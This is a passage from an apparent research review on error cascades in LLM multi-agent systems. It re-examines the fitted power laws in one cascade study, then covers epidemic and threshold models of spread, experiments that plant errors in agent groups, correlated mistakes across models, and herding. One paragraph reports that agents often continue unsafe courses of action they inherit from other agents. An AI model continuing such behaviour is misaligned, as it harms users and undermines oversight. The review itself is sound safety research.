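The fit is much worse for the largest cascades, which matter most here. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted curve for total effort has α = 2.22 and a cutoff of 57 events. It predicts that the largest of 123,400 cascades would have a little over 300 events, but the largest had 1,320. The cascades in the fitted range came in 1,203 different sizes, and only 318 of them can lie between 8 and 325, so at least 885 cascades had more than 325 events. The fitted curve predicts about one.

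Pooling data from different group sizes could explain the mismatch. If every agent acts once per step, 8 agents can produce at most 160 events in a run, while 512 agents can produce up to 10,240. No single cutoff can describe systems with such different limits. Venkatesh and Cui also estimated exponents for each group size and found them stable from about 64 agents up, which suggests that pooling isn't the only source of the tail. To settle the question, they would also need to publish the fitted cutoff for each group size.

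### The reported p-values

Data support a cutoff only if a truncated power law fits them significantly better than a pure one. The truncated version always fits at least as well, because a pure power law is a truncated one with an infinite cutoff. Clauset and colleagues explain that such "nested" comparisons need their own test, based on the chi-squared distribution, in which the p-value depends only on the log-likelihood ratio. In an example from Alstott and colleagues, a ratio of 0.081 gives a p-value of 0.687, as the chi-squared formula predicts.

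Applying the same formula to the ratios in the study gives different p-values from the reported ones:

| Measure | Log-likelihood ratio | Reported p | p from the chi-squared formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation cascade | 2.8 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Revision wave | 1.7 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| Contradiction burst | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Merge fan-in | 3.3 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Total effort | 2.8 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

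Under the correct test, a larger ratio always means a smaller p-value, but contradiction bursts have both a smaller reported ratio and a smaller reported p-value than revision waves. The methods section mentions a test for non-nested distributions, whose p-values depend on the variance as well as the ratio. Using that test could explain the inconsistency, but it isn't valid for nested curves. The appendix does not describe how Venkatesh and Cui calculated the p-values.

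The correction changes the conclusion for two measures. Revision waves do not meet the 0.05 threshold that Venkatesh and Cui use, and contradiction bursts provide no real evidence of a cutoff. The ratios are also surprisingly small for so much data. If total effort followed a truncated power law with a cutoff of 57, a sample this large should give a ratio in the hundreds or more.

### Sixty-four exponents that add up exactly

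Venkatesh and Cui also report 64 exponents, one for each combination of four measures, four types of task and four layouts. These exponents run from 1.82 to 3.07, although the paper states that exponents stay between 2 and 3 across tasks and layouts. Four are below 2, where a pure power law has no finite mean, and one is above 3.

The pattern among the exponents is harder to explain. These are the values for delegation cascades:

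| Task | Chain | Star | Hierarchical | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2.64 | 2.48 | 2.54 | 2.34 |
| Coding | 2.46 | 2.30 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Reasoning | 2.34 | 2.18 | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| Planning | 2.24 | 2.08 | 2.14 | 1.94 |

The exponent is exactly 0.22 lower for planning than for coding in every layout, and exactly 0.30 lower in a mesh than in a chain for every task. The same differences appear for revision waves, contradiction bursts and merges, so ten numbers can reproduce all 64 exponents to two decimal places.

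Separately estimated exponents would not normally match an exact sum of task and layout effects to two decimals, even if the true effects were additive. The study has an average of about 3,300 delegation cascades in the fitted range for each combination of task and layout. By the usual formula, chance alone would shift each exponent by about 0.02, or by about 0.05 for merges. Most of the 64 values should therefore differ from an exact sum in the second decimal, but none of them does.

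The mean of the 16 exponents for delegation cascades also exactly matches the exponent fitted to all delegation cascades together (both are 2.28), and the same is true of the other three measures. A fit to pooled data does not generally equal the average of separate fits, and this pooled fit covers all seven layouts, while the 16 separate exponents cover only four. Results for other models are similarly regular. The exponents for Llama 3.1 70B are exactly 0.12 higher than those for GPT-4o-mini in all four layouts and all four task types where the study compares them.

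A statistical model that assumes task and layout have additive effects would produce such a table. But the study presents each number as the exponent fitted to one condition, and the appendix doesn't describe such a model or offer another explanation.

The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The main results include 411,300 total-effort cascades and 255,300 contradiction bursts, while the appendix gives about 170,000 cascades and about 320,000 bursts.

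Agent cascades may still have a heavy tail despite these problems. If the counts of large cascades are right, some cascades were far larger than an exponential distribution with a similar average would allow. But the exponents and cutoffs are too uncertain to predict rare events or identify the mechanism. Better estimates would require refitting the distributions to the original logs, preferably one group size at a time, or repeating the experiment. No independent replication appears to exist.

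### Runs of error within a single agent

Song and Cai measured errors directly, but within single agents. They compared the agent's picture of its task with the true state at every step, and treated an unbroken run of large errors as an avalanche. They ran 22 experiments in settings that included puzzles, customer service for a shop and an airline, household tasks in a text-based world, and questions that require several documents.

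In the 64-step puzzle, stress level predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen run that collapsed had higher stress than a randomly chosen run that did not about 98% of the time. In the shop setting, where stress arose naturally, the AUROC for predicting later errors was only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted these errors about as well, and adding stress to the prediction improved it only slightly.

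In the shop setting, they also compared several explanations for the sizes of avalanches. Long runs of errors were more common than they would be if errors occurred independently at each step. A Markov model with two states, correct and in error, explained the sizes better. In this model, an agent's chance of error depends only on whether it was wrong at the previous step, and is higher if it was.

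A Markov model of this kind does not produce a heavy tail. If an agent in error has a 90% chance of still being in error at the next step, its runs of error last 10 steps on average, and only about 1 in 34,000 lasts 100 steps or more. The model explained only part of the pattern, so it does not rule out a heavier tail. A lognormal and a truncated power law both fitted the sizes better than a pure power law. Song and Cai take this as evidence of a heavy but bounded tail.

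In the puzzles, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the tasks became longer. Task length alone could explain this growth. Each step adds at most about 1 to the size of an avalanche, so an avalanche cannot be much larger than the number of steps in the task. If some agents lose track early and never recover, their avalanches last until the task ends, so longer tasks produce larger avalanches. This explanation is simpler than a critical point, near which larger systems also have larger avalanches.

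Song and Cai compared pairs of runs to see how much a small difference grew, and found that the growth depended on how far later steps relied on earlier ones. When the depth of these dependencies increased from one to two, the average difference rose from 0.12 to about 1.9. It did not rise further at greater depths, and within a run it levelled off after about 7 to 11 steps. At depths of two or more, a power law described the growth over time better than an exponential in about 70% of the pairs, but its average advantage was very small. A power law in growth over time does not imply a power law in avalanche sizes.

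In the household tasks, long runs of error were unlikely for a different reason. Agents changed their beliefs often, whether or not those beliefs were correct. They dropped incorrect beliefs with a probability of 0.97 and correct ones with a probability of 0.82.

Song and Cai find no support for a "universal or sharply defined critical regime", although their paper's title includes "self-organized criticality". Their reasons are that natural stress had weak predictive power, simple persistence explained part of the avalanche pattern, and remedies that worked in one setting did not work in another.

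Their earlier paper, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), found a sharp change from reliable success to collapse as agents had to track more information and dependencies. Models collapsed at different levels of difficulty, but the change was sharp in all of them. The agent's picture of the world usually failed before the agent took an invalid action. The paper describes this as a phase transition on a "finite grid". Physicists define a true critical point by what happens as a system becomes infinitely large, and the paper makes no claim about that limit. A steep but smooth curve could look the same on a finite grid. The experimenters raised the difficulty themselves, as in the stress experiment, so the result is not evidence of self-organization.

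### The severity of single errors

Individual wrong answers can also vary enormously in how much harm they do. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 10,000 questions to each of 21 openly available models. The answers were rated from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication) in half-point steps, mostly by other language models. Three human experts independently rated a sample of 519 answers, and their ratings ranked the models in much the same order.

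The method comes from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists describe the number N of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − b·m

A smaller b means that large earthquakes are more common relative to small ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. In the range where the formula holds, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Models with the same error rate can therefore differ a lot in how often they make severe errors.

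Severities didn't follow a pure power law for any of the 21 models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an ordinary exponential for four. Wang calls a distribution heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than an exponential over the severity scale, and counts the 17 models that an ordinary exponential didn't fit best as heavy-tailed. This definition is weaker than the usual one because the scale ends at 4 and has only eight levels above zero. A stretched exponential can also fall faster than an ordinary one, depending on its parameters, so the best-fitting family alone doesn't show that the tail is heavy.

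The result also depends on how much harm each point of severity represents. Earthquake magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes corresponds to a power law in the energy released. If each additional point of severity meant ten times as much harm, the harm from errors would also follow a power law, with α = 1 + b, up to the end of the scale. Values of b between 0.57 and 1.31 would give α between 1.57 and 2.31. But Wang did not measure harm in money or any other unit, so the factor of ten is only an illustration.

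The estimates of b depend on the range of the fit. With the language models' ratings, the two models with the smallest b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B, were the only ones fitted over the whole scale of errors; the fits for the others began at 2 or higher. Among conventional "dense" models, larger ones had heavier upper tails when the lower limit of the fit varied by model (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b). With the lower limit fixed at 1.5, the correlation was +0.84. Wang's interpretation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a larger share of their errors are severe fabrications.

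Small errors also predicted large ones poorly. In a test planned in advance, Wang used the errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slope b was similar on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An operator who extrapolates from small failures on routine work could likewise underestimate severe failures, even with the right curve.

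Part of the tail may arise because severe errors are often a different kind of mistake from mild ones. The human experts attributed 71% of the mildest errors to faulty recall of facts and none to fabrication. They attributed 14% of the most severe errors to faulty recall and 39% to fabrication.

These errors come from models that answer questions alone, so they involve no cascade. If agents act on each other's answers, total harm depends on both the severity of the first error and the number of agents it reaches. In the simplest case, the two are independent and total harm is their product. If severity had a power-law tail and the number of agents reached had a much thinner one, total harm would have the same tail exponent as severity.

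## Experiments on how errors pass between agents

An error reaches more agents when each agent accepts it more readily from others. Researchers measure how readily agents accept errors by planting one in a group and recording which agents adopt it. These experiments provide strong evidence that errors spread, but most of the groups have only three to six agents, too few to show how cascade sizes are distributed.

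### An epidemic model of false claims

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. It also drops the claim with probability δ, for example because it notices the mistake. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

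s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

The first term is the probability that the agent already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the probability that it does not yet hold the claim and at least one of the agents it reads convinces it. In the matrix A, a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise.

While few agents hold the claim, the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of s_j over the agents that i reads. The claim then spreads if

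β · ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It is the factor by which exposures multiply per round if every exposed agent passes the claim on.

In a six-agent mesh, every agent reads every other, so each agent exposes five others and the spectral radius is 5. In a six-agent star, a hub exchanges messages with five workers that do not read each other. The hub exposes all five workers to a claim that starts there, and each worker then exposes only the hub. Exposures multiply by five every two rounds, so the spectral radius is √5, or about 2.24.

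Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the mesh, β · ρ(A) is 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the number of agents holding the claim initially grows by about 20% a round. In the star, β · ρ(A) is 0.22, which is below 0.3, so the number eventually shrinks by about 8% a round.

### Near-total spread in small groups

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless random codeword in groups of five agents and counted an agent as affected once the codeword appeared in its output. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each layout.

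| Layout | Spectral radius | β | δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | Depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |

Recovery is close to zero in every layout. If the same values held for six agents, β · ρ(A) would be 1.85 in the mesh and 1.50 in the star, far above the recovery rates. In the five-agent mesh, an agent would keep the codeword for 40 rounds on average and pass it to about 1.5 others per round, so the branching ratio m would be about 59 if there were enough agents left to affect.

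Final coverage was 82% to 100%, which is near-total spread rather than a power-law distribution. One would expect this from a branching process well above its critical point.

The chain shows that the threshold condition, β · ρ(A) > δ, does not predict how far an error travels on a single pass through a workflow. The condition concerns errors that circulate and keep growing. In a one-way workflow, an error can never return to an agent it has already passed, so the spectral radius ρ(A) is zero and the condition cannot hold. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

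The fitted recovery rates are probably too low. Once all five agents in a trial had repeated the codeword, Xie and colleagues counted them as affected in all remaining rounds, which rules out later recovery in those trials. They also fitted two parameters to only four data points per layout. An agent might notice that a false claim contradicts its other information, but it has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword.

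### Where the error starts and how it is worded

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test on six popular frameworks for building agent systems, with three or four agents in each. They added an outdated notice about a data source to one agent's instructions. The error reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, although some groups included a reviewer.

These agents may have trusted the notice because it was part of an agent's instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim into an ordinary message, the claim rarely affected the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 47% of runs. When the claim was presented as a normal part of the task, it affected the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. So β depends heavily on how an error is presented, and a value measured with one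 kind of error may be badly wrong for another.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a star layout, errors that started at the hub reached all agents, while errors that started at a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. The epidemic model doesn't explain this gap, because with the same β on every link and almost no recovery, a worker's error should soon reach the hub and then everyone else. The hubs in these frameworks were evidently much less likely than the workers to adopt an error from another agent.

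This difference could affect the distribution of cascade sizes. If errors start equally often at each of four agents in a star, about a quarter of them spread to the whole group and most of the others stop early. In a large ecosystem, an error at a hub might reach all the agents that depend on it. If hub sizes are heavy-tailed, cascade sizes could then be heavy-tailed too, just as the heavy tail in blackout sizes may come from the sizes of cities.

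Agents can pass on unsafe behaviour as well as false claims. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, found that agents which rarely start an unsafe course of action often continue one they inherit. It did not demonstrate a self-spreading cascade. Tests of agents working alone measure only how often they start unsafe behaviour, which determines how many cascades begin. The size of those cascades depends on how readily agents continue the behaviour they inherit.

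### How many links a group can afford

Links between agents carry useful information as well as errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate how many links a group needs to be accurate and how many it can have before errors multiply.

In their model, a false claim can grow if R is above 1, where

R = q · τ · ρ(A)

Here q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim and passes it on, and τ is the average number of times an agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before it is corrected. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k, so R equals qτk, the branching ratio at the start of a cascade.

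For accuracy, each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its neighbours. If each answer is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time. With 32 agents and τ = 0.12, the two requirements combine as follows:

| Chance of adopting a claim (q) | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Most neighbours with R below 1 |
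|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 31 (everyone) |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 |

If q is 2/3, no network of 32 agents meets both requirements. The designer would have to make the agents more accurate or more sceptical.

Extra links raise R only if they add exposure. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, R doesn't depend on the number of links. Xie and colleagues' fitted values lie between these two cases. β was 0.92 in their chain, where each agent reads one other, and 0.37 in their mesh, where each reads four. The mesh value would have been 0.92 if every link had its full effect, and 0.23 if four links shared the effect of one.

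Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulated cascades and counted an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64 and 19.6% at R = 1.2. The risk rose gradually instead of jumping at R = 1, so keeping R below 1 does not rule out a large cascade in a group of this size.

The next experiment used six agents running on Grok 4.3 and 36 invented tasks. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and received a false report with a stated reliability of 80%. A third of exposed agents adopted the planted error in every layout, so the average number of neighbours who adopted it rose from 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

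That share of one third resulted from the design. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the stated reliabilities, so only the two agents with private sources below 80% could adopt the error. The experiment doesn't measure how easily agents believe each other in ordinary work. It does show that an early estimate of the branching ratio can mislead. With five neighbours, the first agent convinced 1.67 others on average, which suggests runaway growth, but the cascades stopped at a third of the remaining agents because no other agents could be convinced.

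### Predicting spread from single agents

Both epidemic models describe all links with a few shared numbers. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately. Their method, REPA, works in four steps:

1. Run the same workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have another language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.
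3. From many such pairs, estimate how strongly each agent's input depends on the agents before it, and how strongly its output depends on its input.
4. To predict the effect of a new error, multiply these strengths along every path from the error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

For example, suppose each of three agents in a row passes on 70% of any difference it receives. A planted error then reaches the final answer at 34% of its original strength. If the third agent also reads the first one directly, this second path adds 49%, for a total of 83%. Unlike the spectral threshold, REPA works for one-way workflows, because it adds up a limited number of paths. It handles feedback by treating each call to an agent as a separate step.

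Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. They used six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, feedback rounds and a mesh. The predicted and measured effects of errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the prediction ranks all conditions correctly. A regression that related the planted error directly to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

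REPA predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than the regression did. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. REPA could therefore help a designer find the riskiest condition, but not estimate the damage precisely.

Yu and colleagues estimated the strengths separately for each workflow, so they tested predictions for new questions but not new workflows. They also gave the language model that scored the differences information about the planted error, but instructed it not to use this as evidence. Because REPA is linear, doubling an error's strength always doubles its predicted effect, so the method cannot represent a critical point.

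### One agent's error or everyone's

Yu and colleagues also compared giving an error to one agent with giving the same error to every agent that read the shared task input. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The worst case they highlight is a mesh of agents on the 14-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

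An error in one agent's input had little effect in this experiment, whereas Xie and colleagues found near-total spread in the codeword experiment. The difference may be that the other agents here still had the correct evidence, which the agents in the codeword experiment lacked. Giving every agent the error removes that protection but also introduces more errors, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of contagion. The comparison still suggests that in small groups with good evidence, common-cause failures can do more damage than cascades.

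Many agents can pick up the same error from a faulty document. Their models can also make the same mistake, even if the models come from different companies.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

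Better models do not seem to have solved this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means both are wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

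Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the errors of five weaker models as a measure, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on their main benchmark. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as the explanation, because weaker models may find different questions hard.

Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to express how much independent evidence n judges provide if their errors have an average correlation r:

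n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1) · r)

The main test used ten judges, made by giving each of five openly available models two kinds of prompt. Their average correlation was 0.21, so they count as about 3.5 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than two independent ones. The formula behind these counts measures statistical information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

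Errors in numerical estimates can be even more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in single estimates from different small models had a correlation of about 0.59. By the same formula, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

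Shared errors are rarer on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems. On 198 difficult science questions, they agreed six times on an answer that was marked wrong, but two of those answers were correct and in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models made the same assumption or left out the same detail.

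Using different models somewhat reduces the number of errors that agents share. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. After correction for chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more than expected by chance.

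The results for program code are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then let groups of programs vote on each result. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. Knight and Leveson's well-known earlier experiment found that programs written independently by people also often fail on the same inputs.

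### Large joint failures without contagion

A simple model shows how shared errors can cause many agents to fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model j a hidden score for a question:

Z_j = √r · U + √(1 − r) · ξ_j

U represents how misleading the question is and is the same for all models, while ξ_j is specific to model j. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and a model answers wrongly if its hidden score falls on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. The correlation between the models' hidden scores is r. It is higher than the correlation between their errors because the error data include only which side of the threshold each score fell on.

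Suppose 1,000 agents receive the same input, each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, and none of them communicate. The average number of failures is 50 whatever the value of r, but the chance of a large joint failure changes enormously:

| Hidden correlation r | At least 200 fail | At least 500 fail | At least 900 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically never | Practically never | Practically never |
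| 0.2 | 2.3% | 1 in 8,500 | Practically never |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 0.8 | 7.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

If such an input arrived every day and r were 0.5, at least half the agents would fail together three or four times a year. The log would contain many small failures and a few very large ones, which an analyst might mistake for cascades.

This applies only when many agents face the same or very similar questions. If a thousand agents work on unrelated tasks, a shared blind spot affects a few of them at a time. The greatest risk comes from events that affect all of them at once, such as a change to a widely used file format.

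Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged in the same way would have had no other employer to apply to.

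### When shared errors also spread

Correlated errors weaken the case for adding links, because Niu and colleagues assume that an agent's neighbours make independent mistakes. Under the hidden-score model, if each agent is right 65% of the time and the correlation r between agents' hidden scores is above about 0.09, a majority vote cannot reach 90% accuracy with any number of neighbours. Extra links would still spread errors, but they could not provide the accuracy they were added to achieve.

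Shared errors are also harder for other agents to catch. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

Suppose a checking agent approves an answer only if it would have given the same one. The checker is wrong on 10% of questions, and each question has three wrong options. If its mistakes are independent of the first agent's and it picks among the wrong options at random, it approves about 3% of the first agent's errors. If instead it is wrong on half of the questions that the first agent gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the errors. A branching ratio measured with randomly planted errors could therefore be far too low for mistakes that agents share.

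## Experiments on herding and tipping among agents

Epidemic models treat every exposure to an error as a separate chance of adopting it. But an agent that sees what several others have done may ignore an error made by one of them and copy it if five have made it. Groups of such agents can have a tipping point, beyond which a few more adopters lead nearly everyone to adopt it. Researchers have studied tipping in much larger populations than the experiments with planted errors used, but they measured opinions, recommendations and shared posts instead of failures.

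### Watts' threshold model

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gives each agent a threshold φ. The agent permanently adopts a behaviour once at least a fraction φ of its contacts have adopted it. If φ is 1/4, an agent with up to four contacts adopts after one of them does, but an agent with five contacts needs two adopters. Watts calls agents that a single contact can tip "vulnerable".

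Suppose seven agents have this threshold. A exchanges messages with B and C, which both exchange messages with D. D also exchanges messages with E, F and G, which have no other contacts. If A makes an error, B and C each see one of their two contacts in error and follow. D then sees two of its five contacts in error and follows, and so do E, F and G. Without the link between A and C, only B would follow A. D would then see only one of its five contacts in error, which is below its threshold, and the cascade would stop at two agents instead of seven.

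In a large random network, an agent near the start of a cascade rarely has two adopting contacts, so the cascade can at first grow only through vulnerable agents. This early growth is a branching process with

m = Σ_k (k · p_k/z) · (k − 1) · v_k

where p_k is the share of agents with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and v_k is the probability that an agent with k contacts is vulnerable. The first factor is the chance that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. The second counts that agent's remaining links. Watts' cascade condition is that m exceeds 1. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves, for a more general version of the model, that a single random adopter then has a positive chance of reaching a positive fraction of an infinite network. Below 1 it has none.

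For example, suppose φ is 1/4, and three quarters of the agents have three contacts while the rest have six. Only agents with three contacts are vulnerable. A link leads to one of them with probability 0.6, and each has two further links, so m is 1.2 and a global cascade is possible. If half the agents had six contacts, m would be 0.67.

More contacts can therefore protect a network. If links are placed at random and φ is 1/4, Watts' formula gives these values:

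| Average number of contacts | m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.37 |

A single agent can start a global cascade only if the average number of contacts per agent is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Below this range, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, most agents have too many contacts for one adopter to tip them. By contrast, in an epidemic with a fixed chance of infection per link, adding links only makes it easier for the infection to spread.

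Near the lower end of the range, cascades stop because they run out of links, and Watts found that their sizes follow a power law, much like that of a branching process at its critical point. Near the upper end, cascades stop because they reach agents that a single adopting contact cannot tip. Most stay tiny, but if one grows large enough to give these agents a second or third adopting contact, they adopt too and the cascade spreads through most of the network, so the size distribution has two peaks. Watts considers this kind of instability more extreme and harder to anticipate.

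### Measuring how LLM agents respond to their contacts

Watts had to assume the thresholds, but with LLM agents an experimenter can measure them by asking the same question many times. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for 1,000 agents on a simulated social network, all running on the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the agent's contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined got another chance each time one more contact shared the post.

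Baumann and Starnini first measured the agents one at a time. For each of four posts, they varied how many contacts an agent had and how many of those contacts had shared the post, and queried the model 200 times for each combination. This took about two million queries per post.

As agents had more contacts, the fraction of contacts needed to tip them into sharing a post fell, while the number needed rose. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them had shared, depending on the post. The threshold was 18% to 29% with 50 contacts and 8% to 12% with 152. The number of sharing contacts needed rose from about 6 with 20 contacts to between 12 and 18 with 152, a much slower increase than in the number of contacts.

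Agents with few contacts responded very differently to different posts:

| Post | Chance of sharing if one of two contacts has | Chance of sharing if one of three contacts has |
|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 41% | 20% |
| Stop migration | 4% | 2% |
| Defund the police | 69% | 23% |
| Right to own a gun | 100% | 82% |

To predict cascades from these measurements, Baumann and Starnini calculated the probability that an agent has shared after repeated exposures. If an agent shares with a probability of 20% at the first exposure and 50% at the second, the probability that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. They put these combined probabilities into an extension of Watts' theory.

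On a sparse network with an average of two contacts, m was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. A single sharer could not start a global cascade for any of the posts, but the gun post came close, and a small group of initial sharers could tip the network. With 1.6% of agents sharing at the start, its predicted reach jumped to 73%. The simulations with actual LLM agents began at 2% and reached half the network from about 3%. The other three posts spread on this network without a jump. On two denser networks, all four posts had a tipping point, at between 6% and 21% of agents.

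Predictions failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to every agent. Every network tipped from an initial 0.5% of agents when they treated it as a response to the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, but the post hardly spread when they treated it as a response to the number of contacts who had shared it. An operator who measures an agent's threshold in one large group could therefore badly mispredict how a post spreads in a network where most agents have three or four contacts.

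The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, which makes the close match between prediction and simulation less surprising. Agents in real deployments would also see arguments and remember earlier decisions. The results come from one model, one prompt and four posts, and the prompt asked agents to maximize engagement, which probably made them more willing to share. If the model refused to answer five times in a row, the software chose yes or no at random. Sharing a post is also not a failure, and an agent checking a calculation may need far more persuasion than one passing on a slogan.

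### Parallel worlds of song recommendations

Hashemi and colleagues studied herding in a task where agents could also judge the options for themselves. Their song experiment follows Music Lab, a study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. If different songs become hits in different worlds, quality alone cannot explain their success.

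The experiment included 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In one world per model, agents saw no information about others' choices. In eight worlds with weak influence, they saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In the other eight, with strong influence, they also saw the list sorted by popularity.

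Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by comparing each song's share of recommendations, p, with its share among the independent agents, q. They summed p · ln(p/q) over all songs to get the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For instance, a song that rises from a 2% share to 20% contributes 0.46. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

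The choices of a world's first 30 agents predicted songs' later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. This pattern is consistent with cumulative advantage.

Human choices later moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, for example, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half of the experiment to 0.77 in the second. LLM populations did not consistently correct in this way, and under strong influence their average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer experiment might still have shown a correction.

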